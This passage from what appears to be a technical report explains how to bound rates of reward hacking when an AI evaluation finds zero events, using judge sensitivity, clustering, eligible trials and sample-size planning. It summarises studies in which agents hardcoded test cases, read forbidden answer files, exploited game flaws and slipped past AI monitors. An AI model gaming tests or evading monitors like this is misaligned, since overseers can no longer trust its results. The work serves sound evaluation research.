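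The results for the other models suggest that they do. For the 11 models with violations, ρ can be calculated from the published counts of scenarios with violations in both versions, one version or neither. It ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, with a median of 0.6. At the median, 80 runs carry as much information as 50 independent runs, which gives an exact bound of 7.1% on Claude Opus 4.7's rate per run. This assumes that its rare violations would cluster as the other models' more frequent ones do. Even the 40 scenarios may not be fully independent, since 19 of them concern healthcare, pharmaceuticals and clinical trials.

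A larger count can include more repetition. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) tested software that checks whether an AI agent has approval for the exact action it is about to take. The software allowed none of the 1,360 requests it should have stopped, which gives a Wilson upper bound of 0.282%. Those requests came from 68 templates, each adapted to four domains such as payments and email, and each adapted version was repeated five times with different identifiers. Counting only the 272 combinations of template and domain raises the bound to 1.4%, and counting only the templates raises it to 5.3%.

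Wang calls the published interval descriptive and warns that it does not establish an error rate for real deployments. Even the 5.3% would hold only if the templates were a random sample of some population of bad requests, but the project's own authors wrote them, along with the policy and the expected answers. When a developer writes every test case, the number of distinct cases shows how much the test covers, but the cases are not a random sample of what attackers would try, whichever count is used as n.

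### Events that the judge missed

Detector sensitivity, s, is the share of real gaming events that the judge or detection rule flags. If the true rate is r, then at least a share s × r of all runs will receive a flag. An upper bound U on the rate of flags therefore gives an upper bound on the rate of events:

r ≤ U/s

False alarms do not affect this inequality, because they can only add flags.

Suppose a judge flags none of 300 independent runs. The Wilson upper bound on the flag rate is 1.26%. The team also gives the judge 30 runs known to contain gaming, and it catches 24, a sensitivity of 0.8. Dividing the flag-rate bound by 0.8 gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the rate of gaming. With only 30 known cases, though, the Wilson interval for the sensitivity runs from 63% to 91%. Using the lower limit of that interval raises the bound on gaming to 2.0%.

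This last figure combines two uncertain limits and can fail if either is wrong. If each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, the combined upper bound fails at most 5% of the time, so it has at least 95% confidence. Two one-sided 95% limits would guarantee only 90% together, so a team that wants 95% from one-sided limits can set each at 97.5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a more general interval that also uses the judge's specificity, the share of event-free runs that it correctly leaves unflagged. They start from the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula for correcting the results of a screening test:

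corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When there are no flags, this estimate is zero if the specificity is perfect and negative otherwise, so only its interval is useful. If the judge in the example had also passed 100 of 100 known honest runs, Lee and colleagues' interval would end at 2.2%. Much of its width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, but imperfect specificity cannot cause missed events. For a zero count, dividing by the sensitivity is simpler and leaves out that uncertainty.

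Some corrections for judge error can turn a nonzero rate into zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. It sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of pairs. It computes intervals by resampling papers and simulating errors in both accuracy figures. This works well when the judge flags some pairs, but if it flagged none, every simulated result would be zero, and so would the upper limit.

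### When the sensitivity is unknown or very low

The correction is only as accurate as the sensitivity figure it uses. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a system where that figure was close to zero. Their company runs an agent that takes food and drink orders, and an automated gate decides whether each test conversation passes. The gate passed all 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects.

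The Wilson interval for the gate's sensitivity, based on 0 in 23, runs from 0 to 14.3%. At the upper limit, the bound on the share of defective conversations rises from 3.7% to 26%. At the lower limit, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. The comparison is rough because the reviewers counted defects and the gate judged conversations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero count from a judge places no limit on the true rate without independent human data.

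In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the scores wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed no conversations because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. A sensitivity figure must therefore cover the whole process that leads to a reported event. A team that tests only its judge, and then discards flags through a confidence threshold or human review, will overestimate sensitivity.

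The known cases must also resemble the events that the judge might miss. A judge that catches 24 of 30 crude thefts from an answer file may catch far fewer subtle ones. Human labels do not fully solve this problem. When two people independently checked 80 of the company's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. If people and judges both overlook the subtle cases, sensitivity measured on cases that people found will be too high.

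Agreement between judges also doesn't establish their sensitivity, because judges that all miss the same violation still agree. In 96.5% of runs in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, at least three of the four AI judges agreed on whether a violation had occurred, but no human checked the scores.

Asking one judge model to rate the same item repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports tests in which ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. This is due to the same design effect that limits repeated runs of a task.

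When the judge's sensitivity is low, the team needs a better judge, because adding more known cases will still leave the bound loose. A sensitivity of 10% multiplies the bound by ten, even if it is measured precisely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also notes that the general correction becomes unstable, with much wider intervals, when the judge discriminates poorly.

Clustering and missed events can affect the same study. With 40 tasks run ten times each, a ρ of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 80%, correcting for clustering raises the Wilson bound from 0.95% to 5.0%, and correcting for missed events raises it to 6.3%. The second correction is cautious if the judge's misses are random, because an agent that games a task in most of its ten runs gives the judge several chances to notice. If the judge misses the same trick every time, the extra runs don't make detection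 more likely.

### Crashed and excluded runs

Some runs end without a usable result because the agent crashes, the connection fails or the time limit expires. Suppose 12 of the original 200 runs crash and the other 188 are clean. Excluding the crashed runs raises the Wilson bound from 1.88% to 2.00%, a minor change if the crashes had nothing to do with gaming.

The crashes may be closely related to gaming. An agent that tampers with the checker could easily break the test environment, and crashed runs would then be more likely than average to contain gaming. In the worst case, all 12 crashed runs were gaming events, and the upper bound for 12 in 200 is 10.2%. The team can narrow the range of possible counts by having the judge read the partial records, since an attempt may be visible even if the run never produced a score.

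Counting crashed runs as clean is the least defensible choice, because it lowers the bound using runs that nobody could assess. Wang keeps errors in the denominator of *ZeroGate*'s error rates, but does not count them as correct rejections and requires each rate to be reported with the number of errors. Li and colleagues exclude runs lost to environment errors and report the number of valid runs for every model. Llama-4-Maverick had only 74 valid runs out of 80. Claude Opus 4.7 had all 80, so exclusions cannot explain its zero count.

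Exclusions based on the outcome need more care than exclusions for technical faults. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports how consistent agents' scores are both over all completed runs and over only those that clear a minimum standard, because selecting runs by outcome can bias the variance estimate. Rates computed only over passed tasks have the same problem. For a zero count, the team should write its exclusion rule before anyone reads the transcripts, because removing a single run afterwards could turn one event into none.

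## When a test gives the model no reason or means to game it

Even after correcting for repeated tasks, missed events and crashes, the invented team's 200 clean runs may include some that gave the agent no reason or means to cheat. Suppose the agent could have opened the answer file in every run but found it in only 60, and could solve the task honestly in 48 of those. Only the remaining 12 runs, called the eligible trials, tested whether the agent would rather cheat than fail.

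### The rate among eligible trials

As in the zero-inflated model, if gaming happens only in eligible trials, the overall rate q is the share of trials that are eligible, e, times the gaming rate among them, g:

q = e × g

The Wilson bound of 1.88% applies to q. To bound g, the team has to count only the 12 eligible trials, which gives 3.84/(12 + 3.84), or 24%. With so few trials, the exact two-sided bound of 26.5% is safer. If no trial was eligible, Wilson's formula gives 3.84/3.84, or 100%, so the data rule out no value of g.

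| Eligible trials among 200 clean runs | Wilson upper bound on g | Exact two-sided upper bound on g | Chance of seeing no gaming if g is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.9% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| 60 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 13.3% | 13.7% | 7% |
| 12 | 24.2% | 26.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 56.1% | 70.8% | 73% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bounds on q and g are both correct, but they have different uses. The 1.88% bound limits how often gaming would distort scores on this particular mix of tasks. The 24% bound is the one to use for other work. If half of the agent's real assignments gave it the means and a reason to cheat, and it behaved there as it did in the test, the 200 clean runs would be compatible with gaming in up to 12% of all its real assignments.

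Sometimes a team knows the eligible share only as an average, perhaps from a pilot study, and cannot say which runs were eligible. It then has to divide the bound on q by the share. With a share of 6%, that gives 31%. This is higher than 24% because these 200 runs may have contained fewer than 12 eligible ones.

An agent might also game a trial where it had nothing to gain. Such events can only add to the overall rate, so the bound on g still holds after a zero count.

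A reward-hacking rate can depend heavily on which runs are in the denominator. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents small machine-learning tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data. The shortcut raises the agent's score on a public test set but fails on data that the agent never sees. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 20.8% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 had the next lowest, at 50.0%. But in 99 of Kimi's 178 judged runs, its log contained no experiments. In the 79 runs with logged experiments, its rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's.

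The two factors multiply as the formula requires, since 79/178 is 44.4% and 44.4% of 46.8% is 20.8%. The true eligible share may be even smaller, because an agent can engage with a task and log an experiment without ever noticing the shortcut.

### How the sweet spot depends on difficulty

A harder task gives an agent more reason to cheat, because honest work is more likely to fail. It can also make the cheating harder, for example if the agent has to understand a large program before it can tell what the checker looks at. Let honest success be the probability that the agent can solve a task honestly, and exploit skill the probability that it could find and carry out the exploit. If the two are unrelated among tasks of the same difficulty, the eligible share is

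(1 − honest success) × exploit skill

The table applies this to two invented agents that are equally good at honest work.

| Difficulty level | Honest success, both agents | Exploit skill, agent A | Eligible share, agent A | Exploit skill, agent B | Eligible share, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
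| 4 | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Agent A's eligible runs are most common around level 3, because it rarely needs to cheat on easier tasks and rarely can on harder ones. If the team spreads 200 runs evenly over the five levels, about 25 will be eligible. Running all 200 at level 3 would produce about 60 eligible runs and lower the bound on g from 13.3% to 6.0%, while running them all at level 1 would produce no eligible runs.

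Agent B can carry out the exploit only at level 1, where it never needs to. By level 2, where honest work begins to fail, it can no longer carry out the exploit. Because no level gives it both the need and the ability, its zero count is a structural null whether the team runs 200 trials or 20,000. But a small improvement in its exploit skill could change that at level 2 or 3.

The formula is a simplification because honest failure and exploit skill may be related even among tasks of the same difficulty. At level 3, agent A fails honestly on 50% of tasks and could exploit 60%, so both could be true of anywhere from 10% to 50% of tasks. If whatever stops the agent from solving a task also stops it from finding the exploit, the share will be nearer the low end.

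The formula also assumes that models cheat only when they can't solve the task honestly. Models sometimes game tasks that they could solve, because the shortcut is quicker or scores better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 copied stored answers in two steps, while the honest route takes roughly eight. If a trial is eligible whenever the exploit offers some advantage, even level 1 could contain eligible trials.

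### Making honest work harder

A study testing the first half of this model would have to make tasks harder without changing the exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* comes close. Its tasks, such as cleaning data or searching server logs, have standard and hard variants. The hard ones have two to ten times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls (individual commands) on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones.

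Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of 0% on the standard variants, but 1.8% and 1.2% on the hard ones. A team that had used only the standard variants would have reported zero for both models. Rates also rose for the other 11 models. For example, DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%.

Neither of the two Claude increases is statistically significant alone, and the paper bases its claim on the pattern across models. If difficulty made no difference and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability that all 13 would rise is 1 in 8,192. This calculation assumes the models are independent, but they all attempted the same kinds of task, so an unintended quirk of the hard variants could have raised every rate at once.

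The paper's upper bound of 1.3% for the two Claude models also seems too low. The paper uses exact intervals and counts each separately scored step, and each chain of steps, as one observation. Each model attempted 40 task instances and 35 chains. With six steps per instance, that would make 240 steps and 35 chains, or 275 observations, which gives an exact upper bound of 1.3%. The paper doesn't state the total, so 275 is an inference.

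If it is right, the bound ignores the design effect from steps that belong to the same instance. Counting only the 75 instances and chains gives a bound of 4.8%. If Sonnet's true rate on the standard variants were 1.8%, the rate observed on the hard ones, there would be no exploits in 275 independent observations 0.7% of the time, but none in 75 observations 26% of the time. With the smaller count, Sonnet's zero on the standard variants is therefore compatible with its rate on the hard ones.

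The benchmark's chains also suggest that models cheat more when honest work becomes less certain to succeed. Exploit rates rise sharply when a chain reaches five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data or limits the agent cannot test for itself, so the agent no longer knows whether its honest work will pass. Rates then level off or fall slightly at six and seven steps.

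*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varies difficulty over five levels in three games, for instance by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. For most combinations of game and model, the gaming rate rose steadily up to the hardest level, probably because the agent could read a planted solution file or use a flaw in the game's code about as easily in a hard game as in an easy one.

The five-level example behaves the same way if agent A's exploit skill stays at 60% at every level. The eligible shares become 0%, 6%, 30%, 48% and 60%, so the hardest level is the best place to look for gaming. A middle level is best only when exploit skill falls with difficulty. The evidence for the steady rise comes from small samples, though. Each combination of model, game and level had just ten runs, so the exact upper bound for a zero count at any single point is 31%.

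The later *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also found more gaming on harder tasks in ordinary programming work. It put reference solutions and tests in a folder that a notice told agents not to explore, and it rated its 89 tasks as easy, medium or hard by how long models took to solve them honestly. A longer task also gives an agent more time to find the folder, so the trend could reflect greater opportunity as well as greater need.

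### Making the exploit harder

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also tested the opposite change, keeping the game the same while making the solution file harder to find and read. At the easiest of six levels, the instructions gave the file's location. At the next, the agent had to list the contents of its home folder to find the file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many others. Gaming fell steadily as the file became harder to reach.

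Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in all 30 runs at the easiest level and in none of the 30 runs at each of the other five. The exact upper bound for each zero is 11.6%. These zeros are weak evidence of restraint, because the models may never have found the file, and both used the leaked answer whenever they knew where it was. The comparison isn't perfect, since an agent might take directions to a file as permission to open it.

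A model's zero count for one exploit is also weak evidence about its use of other exploits. On the same benchmark's full set of games, GPT-5.4-mini never read a planted solution or interfered with an opponent's instructions, but it exploited flaws in the game code in 40% of the runs where they were present. Some of these cases may have been accidental because, according to the paper, a less capable model can trigger a flaw without meaning to.

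In the invented example, exploit skill fell because harder tasks made the checker harder to exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides evidence that this happens. It changes the tests in two existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written task, producing the impossible benchmarks that NIST recounts. It tells the agent to follow the written task, so the agent can pass only by gaming. Because honest success stays at zero, any effect of difficulty must come through the agent's ability or willingness to cheat.

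In their suite of repairs to large software projects, Zhong and colleagues found that models gamed the impossible version of a task more often when the original task was easier. They suggest that even an agent trying to cheat needs time to understand the code. This is consistent with the rising rates in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, because the planted exploits there worked without much understanding of the task.

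Test designers can also remove the exploit altogether. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, gaming on the impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* combined four defences, including stricter checking and less access to files, and the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% while honest success barely changed. These are good results for a developer who will use the same defences in deployment. But the defences make e smaller, and a zero count in a protected environment does not show what the model would do in an unprotected one.

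### Tests that no honest answer can pass

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 programming problems, along with files containing most of the test cases and their answers. Nine of the problems were ambiguous. For some of these, the checker accepted only one of several correct answers, and for others the tests contradicted the problem statement. An honest, correct solution could therefore fail.

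The study calls it hardcoding when an agent handles particular test cases separately instead of solving the general problem. Hardcoding was far more common on the ambiguous problems:

| Agent | Hardcoding, 145 unambiguous problems | Hardcoding, 9 ambiguous problems | Honest but incorrect, 145 unambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% | 21.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% | 35.2% |
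| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% | 37.2% |

Gemini never hardcoded, even on problems where it had a reason to. It submitted an honest but wrong solution to 54 of the 145 unambiguous problems (37.2%), although the answers were available to it. Counting only those 54 as eligible trials gives an upper bound of 6.6% on its hardcoding rate. This is looser than the 2.5% bound for all 145 problems, but it is still evidence of restraint on problems of this kind.

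The percentages for the ambiguous problems are very uncertain. Codex's 44.4% is four problems out of nine, with an exact interval from 14% to 79%. Gabor and colleagues also note that it is unclear on many of these problems what should count as reward hacking. An agent that sees a correct answer marked wrong may decide that the expected output is the real specification. Still, the contrast with the unambiguous problems is too large to dismiss, and honest failure alone cannot explain it, because the agents often failed on the unambiguous problems too and seldom hardcoded there.

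The same is true of Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks. Honest work can never pass in either of their two suites, so the simple model would put every trial that the agent could exploit in the sweet spot. But GPT-5 gamed only 2.9% of 103 short programming problems, compared with 76% of 349 repairs to large software projects. GPT-5 also had no tools for the short problems and could only submit code and read the test results, while for the repairs it could run commands and edit files.

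GPT-5 was able to cheat on the short problems, despite the 2.9% rate. In a second version of the suite, with the same setup, Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions. GPT-5's gaming rate was as high as 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Because GPT-5 could game nearly all of the problems under looser instructions, the low rate came from a change in g, not a lack of ability.

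If GPT-5 had gamed none of the 103 problems under the strict instructions, the 92% would have been evidence that about 95 of them were within its ability. The exact upper bound on g would then be 3.8%, and the null would be informative for any effect floor above that. One objection is that the strict instructions also removed the reason to cheat, by telling the model that stopping was an acceptable result, so the trials were no longer eligible. Whether this matters depends on the claim being made. The result would be good evidence about how GPT-5 behaves when a user gives such instructions, but poor evidence about how it behaves when a user simply demands that the tests pass.

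Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop had a similar effect on the software repairs. GPT-5's gaming rate on one version fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The change was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. A team that includes this option in its test will therefore see less gaming from some models than it would in a workplace without it.

Gaming can also be more difficult to detect on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues could measure how much cheating an AI monitor misses because a model can pass an impossible task only by cheating. Their monitors caught 86–89% of the gaming on the short problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. A team that replaces easy tasks with realistic ones may therefore gain eligible trials but lose detector sensitivity.

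### Gaming tasks that have an honest solution

Prasad and colleagues built three kinds of task. Two contain a real pattern that an agent can learn from the data, along with leaked information that gives a better score on the public test. In the third, the labels are random coin flips, so no honest method can expect to beat 50% accuracy.

Judges found reward hacking in 16.3% of runs on the task with no pattern, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on the tasks with a learnable pattern. If agents cheated mainly because honest work failed, the task with no pattern should have had the highest rate. Agents on the learnable tasks could have submitted honest work, but the shortcut offered a better score and may have resembled ordinary data analysis.

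The 16.3% also depends on how the study counts events. Agents working on random labels often looked at the public test answers, which the instructions had put off limits, and used them to choose between models. The judges were told not to count this as reward hacking if the submitted solution did not incorporate the leaked answers and scored near chance on the hidden data. The two AI judges also agreed least on these runs, with one finding reward hacking in 11.7% and the other in 21.0%. Successful gaming was thus rarer on the no-pattern task than on the others, but the count leaves out many attempts.

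The results for dataset size fit the incentive model better. Across all the tasks, reward hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think this is because more data makes the real pattern easier to learn, which reduces the advantage of cheating. Reward hacking did not decline in the task with the highest rate, where they think the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score at every dataset size.

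For tasks with a continuous score, the difference between the exploit's score and the honest score measures temptation better than the chance of honest failure does. An agent that can solve every task may still have a reason to cheat if cheating scores higher. A team that excludes all solvable tasks as ineligible could therefore discard the trials in which gaming is most likely.

Prasad and colleagues saw no cheating in some of their preliminary work. They ran five agents in an open-source system that lets an agent improve the training of a small language model by trial and error. They then put the agents under more pressure and set impossible targets, and still found no clear cases. Of these agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro later cheated in 55% of its runs on the final tasks, Kimi K2.5 in 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62%.

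They attribute the zeros partly to the structure of the test. The system enforced a careful experimental procedure, and the work was so open-ended that an agent could always make another small, legitimate change instead of cheating. But they did not repeat these experiments many times, so the zeros may also be underpowered.

Another preliminary zero almost certainly came from too few runs to interpret. Cheating fell from two runs in three to none in three when agents were asked to log their experiments. The exact upper bound for no events in three trials is 71%. In the main study, every agent had instructions to keep such a log, and the average rate of reward hacking was still 57.1%.

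### The same models on different tests

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* ran four recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, on three tests of gaming. The models gamed 78–100% of the impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench* and at most 2% of the problems from *EvilGenie*, with 100 samples for each model. On the benchmark's own tasks, with no warning against cheating, the rates were 23–45%. A report based only on the *EvilGenie* problems would have described all four models as nearly free of gaming.

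Of the four models, GLM-5.2 gamed the most on *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* and the least on the impossible tasks. A model can readily open a forbidden folder but be less likely to write code that satisfies a contradictory test. Its rate on one kind of exploit is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another, and a team should name the exploit when it reports a zero.

The low rates on *EvilGenie* may partly reflect how good models have become at honest programming. Gabor and colleagues found that gaming declined over successive Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had merely moved to tasks harder than those in their fixed set. In the five-level example, suppose a new version of agent A raises its honest success at level 3 from 50% to 90% and keeps the same exploit skill. Its eligible share at that level falls from 30% to 6%, so the team would observe a fifth as much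 gaming there even if the new version took the same proportion of its opportunities to cheat.

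## Setting the effect floor and sample size in advance

The invented team's 12 eligible runs put an upper bound of 26.5% on how often the agent cheats when it has an occasion to. Whether that is low enough depends on the effect floor. A team that picks its floor after calculating the bound can always pick one that the study passes. Fixing the floor first prevents this and determines how many trials the team needs.

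### Choosing a floor

A developer can set the floor from the number of events users could tolerate. Suppose the developer expects customers to give the agent 50,000 tasks a month and could accept 50 gamed results. The floor for the overall rate is then 0.1%. If only half of those tasks give the agent the means and a reason to cheat, the floor for the rate among eligible trials is 0.2%.

The tolerable number may depend on the harm per event. If a gamed result costs $2,000 to find and repair and the developer is prepared to lose $100,000 a month, it can tolerate 50 a month. If human reviewers would catch 80% of gamed results before they cost anything, it can tolerate 250, and the overall floor rises to 0.5%. Other people can check these assumptions more easily than they can check a floor chosen because it was a round number.

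For very severe harms, a single event may be too many. The developer must then limit the probability of at least one event in B uses, which is 1 − (1 − p)^B. Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 uses requires a rate below about 0.001% per use, and a team would need about 298,000 trials with no events to show that with 95% confidence.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) extends this reasoning to dangerous multi-step tasks, where evaluators test each step separately from a prepared starting point. In one example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. Evaluators can then conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent has less than a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 further single-step attempts, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, this holds for only 10 attempts. Both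 figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was from the prepared starting point, which the test itself cannot check.

A third source for a floor is the rate seen in earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 1.8% on the hard variants of *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, so a team testing its successor on the same tasks could set the floor at 1.8% to show that the new model is no worse. This floor is easy to explain, but the earlier rate is an estimate, and is very uncertain if it rests on only one or two events. The earlier rate may also have been unacceptably high.

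Any floor depends on how harms are counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an observed harm rate depends on the scoring rule and how the behaviour is provoked, as well as the model. A 1% floor is therefore more demanding with a judge that flags borderline cases than with a lenient one.

### The link to equivalence testing

Psychologists have a similar concept, the smallest effect size of interest. Lakens recounts in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that researchers tried to replicate findings they suspected were false, such as Daryl Bem's 2011 report that people could predict the future. They wanted to publish informative null results, and a nonsignificant result was not enough for that.

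An equivalence test reverses the usual hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the effect is larger than the smallest one of interest, and the researcher tries to reject it (Lakens, 2016). When the difference could go in either direction, researchers usually use two one-sided tests (TOST). They fix a margin δ, then test whether they can reject every effect above δ and every effect below −δ. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

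A rate cannot be negative, so a zero count needs only one of the two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is at or above the floor f, and the p-value is the probability of n clean runs if the true rate equals f, which is (1 − f)^n. For 200 clean runs and a floor of 1%, that is 13%, so the team cannot reject a rate of 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi likewise treat claims that a dangerous capability is absent as a one-sided test against a safety threshold.

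In psychology, Lakens allows the margin to cover effects that are too small to matter or too small to study feasibly. The feasibility criterion does not carry over well to safety tests, because the number of runs a team can afford does not affect how many gamed results its users can tolerate. If the budget is too small for the floor, the team should say so and leave the floor unchanged.

### Trials needed for a clean pass

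The simplest plan passes the agent only if there are no events. Setting (1 − f)^n to at most 0.05 gives the number of trials for a one-sided exact bound:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f)

For the two-sided Wilson interval, the requirement is n ≥ z²(1 − f)/f.

| Effect floor | One-sided exact, 95% | Two-sided exact, 95% | Two-sided Wilson, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 72 | 73 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 | 381 |
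| 0.5% | 598 | 736 | 765 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 3,838 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 | 38,411 |

Kaur also arrives at 299 requests for a 1% harm rate and notes that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough. AdvBench is far too small for a floor of 0.1%, because a model with exactly that rate would produce no events in 520 requests 59% of the time. Kaur concludes more broadly that existing public benchmarks can support claims about common harms but are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

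The numbers in the table are for independent, eligible trials and a judge that catches every gaming event. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the one-sided requirement for a 1% floor rises from 299 to 373 trials. If only 30% of runs are eligible, the team needs about 1,244 runs to expect 373 eligible ones. Repeated runs of the same task provide less information than runs of new tasks, so a team with few tasks needs even more runs.

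### Allowing for one event

A study that requires zero events to show that an agent's rate is below the floor will often fail to show it, even when the true rate is far below. For example, if the floor is 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of at least one event in 299 trials.

The team can reduce this risk by running more trials and allowing an event. With one event allowed, the number of trials must satisfy

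(1 − f)^n + nf(1 − f)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

For a floor of 1%, that takes 473 trials. Every plan in the next table has at most a 5% chance of passing an agent whose rate is 1% or more.

| Events allowed | Trials | Chance of passing, true rate 0.01% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.1% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 97% | 74% | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 99.9% | 92% | 59% |
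| 2 | 628 | over 99.9% | 97% | 71% |

If the team expects a true rate near 0.01%, the zero-event plan is adequate and needs the fewest trials. If it expects a rate nearer 0.1%, the 174 extra trials are probably worth running. Even with two events allowed, an agent with a true rate of 0.3% fails the study 29% of the time, so a failed study does not show that the rate is above the floor.

The team has to choose between these plans before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one event, and then runs another 174 to try to meet the one-event rule. An agent with a true rate of 1% would pass at the first stage 5.0% of the time and at the second another 2.6%, for a total error of 7.6%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues likewise warn that, in their own method, the combined rule needs its own calibration if evaluators choose the counts or the acceptance rule after seeing responses, or allow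 a pass after a nonzero response.

A two-stage plan can meet the 5% limit if the team calibrates it in advance. For example, the agent could pass after 368 clean trials, or after 497 trials if there was exactly one event in the first 368 and none afterwards. An agent with a true event rate of 1% would then pass just under 5% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, the agent would pass 92% of the time, the same as under the fixed 473-trial plan, but the study would need at most about 400 trials on average.

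### Checking the results as they arrive

Sequential tests extend this idea by letting the team check after every trial. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive one from the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two candidate rates fit the data so far. They report that when the capability is absent, their test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-sample test with the same guarantees.

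In a simple version, the team compares a rate of 0.1% with the 1% floor. It starts with a ratio of 1. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because a clean trial is slightly more likely at the lower rate. Each event multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The agent passes when the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or more, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the team checks it.

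Allowing early looks raises the number of trials an agent with no events needs to pass from 299 in the fixed plan to 332. One event delays the pass to trial 587. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% eventually passes, after about 445 trials on average. If the rate is above about 0.4%, the ratio tends to fall and the study could go on indefinitely without a pass, so the team should also register a maximum number of trials.

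In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) assume that a developer can fix or plan for any type of failure it has already seen, so the remaining danger comes from types it has not seen. Their method gives an upper bound on the probability that the next run reveals a new type. The developer can check this bound after every run and stop testing when it falls below a threshold fixed in advance. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the bound was tighter than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checks.

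When a study has found no failures, any failure would be of a new type, so the bound on new types also applies to the overall failure rate. After the first failure, the two quantities differ. For example, an agent that repeatedly reads the same answer file could have a high gaming rate but a low probability of revealing a new type of failure. A team that wants to limit gaming in deployment should therefore use a bound on new types only if it can prevent the old ones.

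### Several behaviours at once

A safety report may cover ten behaviours. If all ten had true rates exactly at the floor and the team tested each independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one falsely passed would be 40%. One of the two corrections Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of behaviours. With ten, each needs a p-value of at most 0.5%, which raises the number of clean trials needed for a 1% floor from 299 to 528.

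The Simes correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.5%, the second with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the tenth. If all ten behaviours have clean results in 299 trials each, every p-value is 4.95%, so the tenth is below its 5% threshold and the test rejects. But on its own, the Simes test rejects only the hypothesis that all ten rates are at or above the floor. It also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways.

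Whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. A developer that will release the agent only if all ten behaviours pass does not need one. If any behaviour's true rate is above the floor, that behaviour has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the agent has at most a 5% chance of being released. A developer that will announce whichever behaviours pass does need a correction.

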